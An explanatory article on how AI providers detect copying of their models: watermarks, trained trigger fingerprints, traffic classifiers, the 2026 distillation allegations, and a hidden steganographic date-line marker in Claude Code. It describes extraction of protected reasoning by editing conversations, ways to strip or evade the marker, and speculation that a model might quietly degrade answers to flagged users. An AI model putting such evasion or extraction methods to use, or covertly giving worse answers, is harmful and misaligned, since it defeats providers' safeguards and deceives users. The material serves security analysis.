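# Hidden tracking and identifiers in deployed AI models: how owners detect copying, and the security risks

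## What is model copying, and where can an owner hide a mark against it?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, programs that answer written requests, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send prompts and receive only the answers. A rival who collects enough of those answers can train a competing model on them. Providers try to catch or deter this by watching their traffic and by placing marks, often hidden, in their software, in the answers or in the model itself.

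### Distillation, theft and resale

In distillation, engineers train one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher.

Suppose a small company wants a model that explains faults in computer code. It writes 50,000 short programs with one fault in each, asks the teacher to find and explain each fault, and stores each program with its explanation. Then it takes a weaker model, the student, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) so that the student gives a higher probability to each next word of the teacher's explanation. After enough rounds, the student can explain faults in programs outside the original 50,000, and the company hasn't had to write any of the explanations itself.

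A distiller can collect more than finished answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also describes requests for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a task. Providers usually hide these traces because they make such good training material. A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and training pushes the student towards the high-scoring ones. An outsider has only the teacher's outputs to work from, while a developer distilling its own model can also use the teacher's internal probabilities.

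Most distillation is routine. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of abusing the technique, but describes it as "a widely used and legitimate training method". A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation in a way a claimant could act on, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that existing US export controls do not cover it. AI experts cited by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Distillation becomes unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it, normally in the terms of use. A distiller who ignores those terms may be in breach of contract, and one who opens accounts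 under false names may break other laws as well, but in both cases the wrong is in how the distiller got the answers.

Unlike distillation, stealing a model's weights lets the thief run the original model, with all its abilities and without any training. Developers guard against this theft with security measures and checks on their own staff. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observed that distillation gets around those defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. Once one developer has trained and released a student model, others can distil from it without contacting the original provider.

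Unauthorised resale is harder to distinguish from distillation in practice. Many gateways, the servers that sit between a user's program and the provider, are harmless (an employer may run one to control costs), but others belong to resellers who buy accounts in bulk and sell access to people the provider refuses to serve. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell its model Claude in China. A programmer in Shanghai who pays a reseller to use Claude for help with a website breaks Anthropic's rules but is not distilling the model. Distillers also use resellers, however. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The fact that a request came through a reseller is therefore weak evidence of copying.

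### Four places for a mark

The first place an owner can hide a mark is the client, the program on the user's machine that sends requests to the model. Its maker can make it add information to each request, either openly in a labelled field or disguised as ordinary formatting, like the marker in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that became public in June 2026. Anyone who can take the program apart or record what it sends can find such a mark, as can the operator of a gateway, who may also remove it. The provider can use the mark to learn something about the machine or the route, such as whether the request passed through a reseller, but not to show that anyone trained a model on the answer.

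When a request arrives, the provider can compare it with millions of others to find accounts that share a payment card, send near-identical prompts, or work around the clock. This analysis runs on the provider's servers, where users can't see it. It can reveal that several hundred accounts belong to one operation, and sometimes who runs it. But the provider's records don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the servers.

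A provider can hide a mark in generated text by using a secret key to bias the model's choice of words. This creates a text watermark, a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can readily detect. The key holder can use the watermark to show that a passage came from a particular model and, if some of the pattern survives training, that a second model learned from such passages. Generated text is the natural place for a mark meant to catch a distilled copy, because the copy is trained on the original model's answers.

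A model's weights can carry a planted identifier, which many papers call a fingerprint. The owner trains the model to give a fixed, odd response to a secret trigger, an input that no ordinary user would type. The owner can later try the trigger on a suspect model through normal access, without seeing its weights. The right response suggests that the suspect model was derived from the owner's weights, through theft or misuse of a model released under licence. A model distilled from the original's ordinary answers may never have encountered the trigger, so a planted identifier is better for detecting stolen weights than for detecting distillation.

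### What a detection test can establish

Checking for a mark rarely gives a plain yes or no, so somebody has to judge whether the signal is stronger than an innocent party would produce by accident. For that judgment, the owner first needs an innocent hypothesis, an exact statement of what the data should look like if no copying took place.

Take an owner who has trained 20 secret questions into a model and drawn the planted answer to each at random from ten options. An unrelated model has at most a one in ten chance of giving any particular planted answer, whatever its own preferences, because the draw had nothing to do with it. It should get about two right. Suppose the suspect gets eight. The p-value is the probability that an innocent model would score at least that high:

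$$p = \sum_{k=8}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\,(0.1)^k\,(0.9)^{20-k} \approx 0.0004$$

That is about one chance in 2,400. If the owner decided beforehand to call a model a copy only when p falls below 0.001, the false positive rate, which is the share of models wrongly flagged among those that are not copies, would be at most one in a thousand.

The calculation is trustworthy because the owner made the random choices it depends on. Tests on traffic lack that basis, because the provider has to use past customers to estimate how normal ones behave, and some honest customers behave very strangely. A university group that grades thousands of answers with Claude, for example, looks a lot like a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation method on its list also has benign uses.

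When copiers are rare, even a test with a low false positive rate can flag mostly innocent customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, a test that catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. Likewise, a p-value is not the probability that the accused is innocent. A low p-value is also evidence only against chance as an explanation. For example, the test would give the same result if a developer had gathered the teacher's answers from public web pages where users had posted them.

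### The allegations of 2026

American developers made their main accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Lawfare reported that Google cited a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

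Anthropic said it had identified the companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It used request data to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched other request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic matched that company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic switched to it within 24 hours. If the descriptions are accurate, this is good evidence of who sent the requests. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with them, so outsiders cannot check the matches or estimate how often such matching is wrong. The totals count exchanges, so they don't show how much of the material went into any finished model.

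Anthropic reported larger figures in a letter of 10 June, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The US government had already made similar accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about campaigns by mostly China-based actors, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

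In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also advised providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

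The advisory lists the American models that each company supposedly used, so it is easier to check than most intelligence documents. NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it used include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during that year, so a careless date seems more likely than an invented list. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat the advisory's details as settled.

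OpenAI followed on 30 September by accusing people working on behalf of Moonshot of being behind a "core cluster" of suspicious activity in July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution and withheld further information "for security reasons". The concern is valid because a copier who learns which signal exposed the operation can change it, but withholding the evidence also means the public has to take OpenAI's word for the attribution.

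### The replies, and the question of motive

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

One exception came in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen reported that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The dates count against the idea that K3 was made entirely from Fable 5, but they don't rule out a short final round of training on Fable 5's answers, or heavier use of older Claude models, several of which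 are also on the agencies' list for Moonshot.

The Chinese government has responded more fully, but with different arguments. In a statement carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused Washington of double standards, saying American firms distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions. Chen and Li wrote in the state-run *Global Times* that the advisory "provided no evidence" (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

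The foreign ministry is right about the technique, and its accusers agree. The comparison with American firms is weaker, because many Chinese models are free to download and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model under a permissive licence as authorised. The Chinese companies, by contrast, are accused of using false accounts and evading restrictions. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that the ministry's reply appealed to China's technological self-reliance and addressed none of the allegations against particular companies.

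A further objection is that the disclosures double as lobbying, which they plainly do. In its February post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported, and it sent its June letter on Alibaba to the US Senate. Other American companies want the opposite. Caixin Global reported that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter on 24 July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful extraction. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips and Meta advertised its own use of distillation a few weeks later.

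An accuser with a stake in the matter can still be right, and the details about timing and staff profiles would be risky to make up. But pursuing the accusation through lobbying instead of in court has affected what the public can know. The specialist who spoke to Caixin thought American companies had turned to lobbying because the law gave them no clear basis for a civil suit. In a lawsuit, the accused could have demanded the records and had their own experts examine them, but a company doesn't have to hand over its records to the accused when it writes to a senator.

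## What did the hidden marker in Claude Code do, and was it a backdoor?

Outsiders could not examine the records behind Anthropic's February accusations, but in June 2026 they got a close look at one of its detection methods because it ran on users' own computers. The coding tool Claude Code reads files, edits projects and runs commands on a developer's machine, sending text to a Claude model as it works. From early April to the end of June, it could also hide a short message to Anthropic in the punctuation of a sentence about the date. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data is called steganography.

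The most detailed reading of the code is *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published on 30 June by a developer who uses the name Thereallo (2026). Thereallo describes taking apart version 2.1.196 out of concern for privacy, believing that a program with this much access to a machine should be boring.

### How the program chose a date line

Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which is text the program supplies alongside the user's words. One line of it gives the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo found a function that could swap the apostrophe in "Today's" for a lookalike character and could also write the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

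The function first read ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which sets the address where the program sends its requests. If the user had left this setting empty or used Anthropic's own address, the function stopped and produced the ordinary line. The marker ran only for people who had entered another address, usually that of a gateway, so it probably never ran for most users.

Anthropic supports such setups and publishes a technical guide, *LLM gateway protocol*, for organisations that want to run their own gateway. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis by the security vendor Penligent, lists inspecting traffic for leaks and testing software among the ordinary reasons for running a gateway.

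For anyone with a custom address, the function checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two standard settings for mainland China. Hong Kong has a separate setting, so a machine using it would not have matched.

It then compared the hostname, the part of the address that names the server, with a list of domains. The developer Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries. Each entry matched a domain and everything under it, so the entry "cn" covered every address in China's national domain. Other entries belonged to companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, to Chinese cloud services, and to apparent resellers with names like claude-opus.top. A company can run a gateway for its staff on its own domain, which may be why the list includes shopping and video sites.

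The last test searched the hostname for 11 keywords, most of them names of Chinese AI developers or their services: deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim (minimax spelled backwards), zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. It was looser than the earlier tests because a keyword counted wherever it appeared in the hostname. Minimax is also a standard algorithm in game-playing programs, so a university server named after it would have matched.

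Anthropic stored both lists disguised. The program combined each character's numeric code with 91 using XOR, an operation that reverses itself when applied a second time, and wrote the result in base64, a common way to represent data as plain letters and digits. For instance, XOR with 91 turns "cn" into "85" and "85" back into "cn". The number 91 was in the program too, so anyone with the program could decode the lists. The disguise kept the names from turning up when somebody searched the file for "deepseek", which is presumably all Anthropic wanted.

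### Eight date lines, three bits

The two hostname checks determined which apostrophe was used, and the time zone determined which separator was used. In the table, codes beginning with "U+" are the characters' numbers in Unicode, the standard catalogue of written characters.

| Hostname on domain list? | Keyword in hostname? | Chinese time zone? | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | ' (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 |
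| No | No | Yes | ' (U+0027) | 2026/06/30 |
| Yes | No | No | ’ (U+2019) | 2026-06-30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | ’ (U+2019) | 2026/06/30 |
| No | Yes | No | ʼ (U+02BC) | 2026-06-30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | ʼ (U+02BC) | 2026/06/30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | ʹ (U+02B9) | 2026-06-30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ʹ (U+02B9) | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two separators give $4 \times 2 = 2^3 = 8$ different lines, so the marker could carry three bits of information, one for each yes-or-no check. Penligent cautions that this is only the channel's capacity. Reading the client's code can't establish that Anthropic's servers used all eight lines.

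The first line in the table is identical to the one that users without a gateway sent. The marker therefore did not flag an engineer in Berlin using an ordinary company gateway with no listed domain or keyword in its address. It indicated some kind of Chinese connection, not gateway use alone.

Schmalbach ran the relevant code on its own to reproduce the case of a computer on Shanghai time that sends its requests to deepseek.cn. The address isn't Anthropic's, so the function continues. The hostname matches the domain list because it ends in ".cn", and it matches the keywords because it contains "deepseek". Together, these matches select U+02B9. The time zone also matches, so the date gets slashes, and the result is the last line of the table. Even this line, the most incriminating of the eight, doesn't establish that DeepSeek runs the server, because a reseller might put "deepseek" in a domain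 name to advertise what it sells.

An engineer in Shanghai might work for a German manufacturer and use the company's gateway at an address such as ai.example.com. The hostname matches nothing, so the apostrophe doesn't change, but his time zone turns the hyphens into slashes. A customer of a small reseller that Anthropic hadn't yet discovered would produce the same line, and so would a colleague visiting from Munich whose laptop had switched to the local time zone. The engineer may be breaking Anthropic's rule against use in China, but he isn't reselling or copying the model.

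A marked line could also appear by accident. Word processors automatically insert U+2019, the curly apostrophe, and a gateway that made the same substitution would have turned an unmarked line into one that indicated a listed domain.

The design made some sense as a way to catch resellers. When a user connects through a gateway, Anthropic sees the gateway's network address instead of the user's, and a reseller will usually forward requests under accounts that it controls. But the user's copy of Claude Code has the gateway's address in its settings. The program could expose which accounts a reseller was using by writing a clue from those settings into the prompt, which the gateway has to pass on for the model to respond. The domain list could also flag users whom the time zone check would miss, since Anthropic also bars the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whose staff may be in any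 time zone.

The keyword check is harder to explain. Many people point Claude Code at DeepSeek's own service to use DeepSeek's cheaper model with Anthropic's program. Their requests carried the keyword apostrophe but went to DeepSeek, so Anthropic would not normally have received them. The best suggestion from developers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, was that a Chinese lab might run a server that records its users' sessions and forwards some or all of them to Claude, to collect the answers as training data. That would fit Anthropic's stated purpose, but nobody has shown such a server in operation. Schmalbach captured no live traffic and did not claim that every gateway forwarded the marker.

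### Discovery, removal and the missing figures

The Reddit user LegitMichel777 made the first public report of the marker. According to Kocpc's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*, the user noticed that version 2.1.196 turned off a feature called Remote Control when requests went through a proxy, began taking the program apart, and found the marker by chance.

Others soon checked the finding. Schmalbach found that version 2.1.90 inserted the plain date, while 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196 passed it through the new function. Adnane Khan, a security researcher, examined versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and judged the report "verified true in every material particular", according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*. China's vulnerability database later listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, which is consistent with both checks.

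Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, explained the marker in a post on X. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes him as calling it "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. He added that the team had since put stronger measures in place and had "been meaning to take this down for a while".

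His dates are slightly off, or at least incomplete. The Decoder dates the release of version 2.1.91 to 2 April. *Inside Claude Code* examines the source code that leaked in March, but that was version 2.1.88, which is too early to contain the marker. The team may have started work on the marker in March and shipped it in April. Either way, it came out in spring, which rules out the suggestion in Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) that the US export controls of 12 June prompted it.

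Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic was already planning to remove the marker. The copy that Thereallo examined bore a signature dated 29 June, so the company was still shipping the marker a day before the detailed analysis appeared. That doesn't contradict Shihipar, since software teams often leave old experiments in place, but it does mean that publicity determined when the marker was removed. Version 2.1.197, without the marker, came out early on 1 July.

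The Decoder found no mention of the check in Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.91, and Agentpedia found no mention of its removal in the public list of changes for 2.1.197.

Shihipar's post also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the experiment. Penligent observed that Anthropic had published no technical account of how its servers processed the marker or how long they kept the result. Anthropic has also not said how many requests or accounts the marker flagged, so outsiders can't tell how many resellers it caught or how many people like the engineer in Shanghai it placed under suspicion. They can only infer that the servers read the marker at all, though the inference is safe because there would have been little point in sending it otherwise.

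Penligent also raises the open question of whether the marker respected DISABLE_TELEMETRY, the documented setting that turns off the program's routine reports to Anthropic. The functions that Thereallo published don't check that setting, so someone who had opted out of telemetry would apparently still have sent the marker.

### Easy to evade, and hardest on unusual setups

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a real interest in finding resellers and distillers, and wrote that the marker was "not a malicious feature", but objected to the method as "a weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust". To detect gateways, Anthropic could have sent a labelled field, documented it and mentioned it in the release notes.

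A dishonest gateway can delete a labelled field, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. Even an honest gateway might not pass it on, because Anthropic allows gateways to keep certain parts of a request for their own use. This is a good argument for keeping the exact form of a signal secret, but a weaker one for concealing that any signal exists. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have announced that prompts may include routing information, without giving the details. Resellers would then have started looking for the marker, but it was already not hard to find for anyone who looked.

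Once someone knew about the marker, they could evade it in minutes. Thereallo lists several ways, including changing the hostname, changing the time zone and altering the program. For example, a user could run a small relay on the same computer and give Claude Code the address "localhost", which matches neither list. The operator of a gateway could remove the marker for every customer by replacing the odd apostrophes and slashes before forwarding the prompt.

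Several developers on Hacker News thought this missed the point. Defeating one known trick is easy, they argued, but a distiller has to defeat all of them, including those nobody has found, and check again whenever Anthropic releases a new version. A single researcher who updates Claude Code without waiting for the cleaned copy can expose the whole operation. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic may only have wanted a snapshot of where reselling was happening, and never expected the marker to last. Both ideas are plausible, and the second fits Shihipar's word "experiment". But on either view, the marker's value depends almost entirely on what Anthropic learned in the three months before its discovery, which the company hasn't published.

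Thereallo also overstated the harm somewhat in saying that the marker "mostly punishes" people who are easy to identify, "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Requests sent through an ordinary company gateway outside China carried no mark in the date line, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic suspended or restricted anybody because of the marker. But a narrower version of the complaint holds up, because a distiller who had read the code could send an unmarked date line, while a foreign company's employee in Shanghai, or a firm renting a server from Alibaba's cloud service, kept sending a marked one without knowing it.

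Developers disagreed about how much this mattered. Agentpedia reports that the most popular Reddit thread had an unusually low approval rate of 73%, and that its top comment dismissed the affair, arguing that ordinary software collects far more. In China, 机器之心 (2026), an AI outlet for technical readers known in English as Synced, wrote in *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* that Anthropic's motive was easy to understand and that the dispute was about its method. When a company discloses its telemetry, developers can read the documentation, block the connection or decide to put up with it. Because the marker was hidden, they didn't have that choice, even though Claude Code may have access to their source code and passwords.

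### Why China and Alibaba called it a backdoor

By the end of the week the marker became public, Alibaba had banned its employees from using Claude Code at work. In an internal memo quoted in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026), the company cited "back-door risks" and put the program on a list of high-risk software.

Alibaba had good reason to feel singled out. Several of its domains were on the list, and Anthropic had accused it of large-scale distillation only weeks before. It also had other reasons to want its staff to stop using Claude Code. An anonymous source told Reuters, cited by Belanger, that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Alibaba also sells its own coding tool, Qoder. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists Qoder among the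 Chinese products that stood to gain, along with ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode.

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a cybersecurity platform of the industry ministry, issued an alert about a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. According to Reuters' *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), the NVDB described a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send sensitive information, including users' location and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without their consent. It rated the threat "severe", as translated in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

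The NVDB's advice was milder than its language. It told organisations to check their machines and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, to restrict what development tools can reach on the network, and to monitor traffic for leaks. A day earlier, Malwarebytes, an American security firm, had given developers some of the same advice, including to capture the program's requests and search them for hidden markers. By recommending an upgrade, the NVDB also treated Anthropic's newer versions as safe, so it was probably not trying to drive the program out of China.

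When the NVDB advised Chinese users to uninstall Claude Code, Anthropic replied that those users were never supposed to have it (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). The company says the code was an anti-abuse experiment, not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*).

The point about authorisation is correct under the terms of use, and it explains why the program checked for Chinese time zones. But it concerns who was entitled to use Claude Code, and the NVDB had asked what the program was sending. It also doesn't cover everyone the marker could affect. A user in Berlin who went through a listed router also sent a marked line, as Schmalbach demonstrated with the address proxyai.com. Whether a company owes unauthorised users an explanation depends partly on privacy law, which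 doesn't generally limit protection to people with a valid subscription.

### What the code sent, and two meanings of "backdoor"

The NVDB was right that Claude Code contained a built-in monitoring mechanism and that users had received no specific notice of it. One commenter on Hacker News argued that users had consented anyway, because Anthropic's privacy policy mentions information about their devices and the third-party services they connect. Few readers, however, would infer from that wording that Claude Code hid a marker in an apostrophe.

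The allegation about location is true only in a limited sense. The marker conveyed whether the computer's clock was on mainland Chinese time. It contained no city, coordinates or network address, and Schmalbach found nothing in the function that looked up the user's public address or checked for a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Chow wrote that Anthropic had confirmed using the code to track users' locations, but Shihipar, as quoted by The Decoder, mentions resellers and distillation, not location.

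"Identity-related identifiers" is the least accurate part. Three bits can sort users into at most eight groups, too few to identify an individual user. They don't identify a company either, because all 147 domains produced the same result, so Anthropic could not have distinguished Baidu's gateway from claude-opus.top from the marker alone.

There are two more charitable readings of the phrase. Anthropic could link the three bits to the account that sent the request, and it knows a good deal about its accounts. The code Thereallo printed also shows that the program could put the user's email address in the same part of the prompt as the date, so an investigator who captured a whole request might well have seen an identifier there. But the email address was in plain text, labelled as the user's, and was not part of the hidden message. Press accounts of the alert don't say which data the NVDB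 meant.

A backdoor is a concealed way to gain access to a system or control over it, such as a secret administrator password. Penligent checked the marker for the usual features of a backdoor, including bypassed logins, remote commands, stolen credentials and file collection, and found no evidence of any of them. The marker sent out a very small amount of information but gave nobody access to the system. Claude Code has had real security flaws, some of which let attackers run commands, but Penligent notes that those were separate bugs with their own fixes.

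LegitMichel777 worried instead that a company willing to hide one thing in Claude Code could hide others, even remote control, since the program can already read files and run commands. That worry is reasonable, but it would apply even without the marker, because users grant that access when they install the program. By hiding the marker, though, Anthropic showed that it would conceal a function from its customers when it thought the purpose good enough. Thereallo concluded that this made "every other privacy claim harder to believe". Schmalbach declined to call the code proven spyware and settled on "covert route fingerprinting", which describes what it did more accurately than "backdoor".

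AI researchers also use "backdoor" to mean hidden behaviour that is trained into a model's weights and set off by a trigger. The marker doesn't fit this meaning either, since it was ordinary code in the client and required no change to any model. But Claude processes the date line as part of the prompt, unlike a normal telemetry field, and a model could in principle learn to give worse answers after an odd apostrophe. Some commenters on Hacker News suspected Anthropic of degrading its answers to users it had identified, but they offered no evidence that it did so here. The client's code can't show whether it did. To find out, someone would have to give Claude the same tasks many times under each of the eight date lines and compare the results.

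## How do providers spot copying from the traffic on their own servers?

Anthropic removed the marker from Claude Code after three months, but it can still look for distillers on its own servers, which every request must pass through.

### What a provider can see

Providers can see the time, network address, account name and full prompt text of each request, along with the account's payment method, sign-up date and price plan. Hardly any of this is suspicious by itself, so they look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

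Providers can start with the volume of requests, because training a student model takes a lot of answers. Repetition is often more informative, because distillers tend to generate prompts with scripts, while people rephrase their questions as they go. The small company with 50,000 faulty programs, for example, would send the same instruction 50,000 times with a different program attached each time.

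Providers can detect copying by looking for links between accounts that may each look harmless alone. Anthropic found synchronised requests, identical patterns and shared payment methods in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. It interpreted these as signs of load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests over many accounts to send more of them and attract less attention.

Providers can also compare what customers use with what they pay for. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to monitor the ratio of subscriptions to usage, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use or use as much as a whole enterprise. The agencies allege that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A flat monthly price is based on one person's use, so a subscription shared by five engineers will show unusually high usage, but so will that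 of a single engineer who leaves a coding agent running overnight.

Because every signal has innocent explanations, providers combine several in a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a request or an account is to be abusive. Suppose a provider has 1,000 honest customers for every distiller, and three signs are each 20 times as common among distillers: a payment card shared with other accounts, prompts built from a template, and activity around the clock. If the signs occur independently, the odds that an account showing all three belongs to a distiller are

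$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 20 \times 20 \times 20 = 8$$

to one, which is a probability of about 89%. But a university group that grades exam answers by program might show all three for a single innocent reason. If the signs always came together, among honest customers and distillers alike, seeing all three would tell the provider no more than seeing one. The odds would then be 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. A classifier can learn such overlaps from past cases, but only if the provider knows which of its past customers really were distillers, and often it can only guess.

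### How resellers hide distillation in other people's traffic

Suppose a distiller wants a million answers and buys them through a reseller with 20,000 accounts, about the size of the network Anthropic described in February. Each account handles only 50 of the distiller's requests. If it also handles 950 requests from the reseller's other customers, distillation makes up 5% of its traffic, and the account looks like it belongs to one busy person with wide interests. A request cap low enough to prevent this would also block many ordinary developers.

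The provider has to compare prompts across accounts instead, and distillers make that harder too. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe third-party services that automatically disguise information about the user, and distillation systems that switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned accounts this way, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

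The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection) to compare what they see. This could reveal the full size of a campaign that looks small to each of them. But if one company wrongly suspects an honest customer, its competitors could come to suspect that customer too.

OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at once, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. This makes more sense than banning accounts one at a time when an operation can replace an account in hours, but it relies heavily on the links between accounts. A reseller's other customers lose access along with the distiller, and colleagues at an honest company could be banned by mistake because they may also share a payment card and a network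 address.

### The campaign of July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the company's term for the reasoning traces it withholds from users. OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson reported that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 prompts that fit a common extraction pattern, sent by 4,000 users. By 28 July, when the company said it had "fully disrupted" the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

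At the peak, each user sent an average of only four matching prompts in two days, so a limit on volume would have been useless. OpenAI could recognise the operation by what the prompts asked for. The operators had found that they could get a model to reveal hidden reasoning by reusing it outside the conversation that produced it, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases. Few ordinary customers would have reason to write such prompts, so these were probably much easier to pick out than requests to explain a bug.

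OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. People who use the same technique send similar prompts even without coordinating, so some of the 15,000 users may have belonged to separate groups or learned the technique from one another.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. But outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the flaw may have gone unfixed for a while after the operation ended. OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same flaw, and it shared what it knew with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

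### Protecting the reasoning itself

Anthropic distilled its own Claude Opus 4.8 to measure how much a student model gains from reasoning traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reported that the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, when trained on full traces and 71.8% when trained on summarised ones. OpenAI found that full traces gave a similar advantage in cybersecurity. But a distiller who gets only the summaries can still train a capable model.

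A provider can't simply keep the traces to itself, because a model needs its earlier reasoning to work through a long task. Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use Claude, returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the customer's program sends them back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that a user could exploit this arrangement by editing the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

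Anthropic's servers now check that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the server discard the block and continue. The check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Distillers have a particular interest in models of this class. The only misuse case involving Fable or Mythos models in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was distillation.

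On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check covers only accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees distillation most concentrated among new accounts. A reseller with a stock of older accounts would avoid the check on those models. On most of the six models, a block also works only for the account that created it and linked accounts. This makes it harder for banned distillers to move their collected conversations to new accounts, and it protects honest customers who accidentally leak a conversation whose reasoning contains private information.

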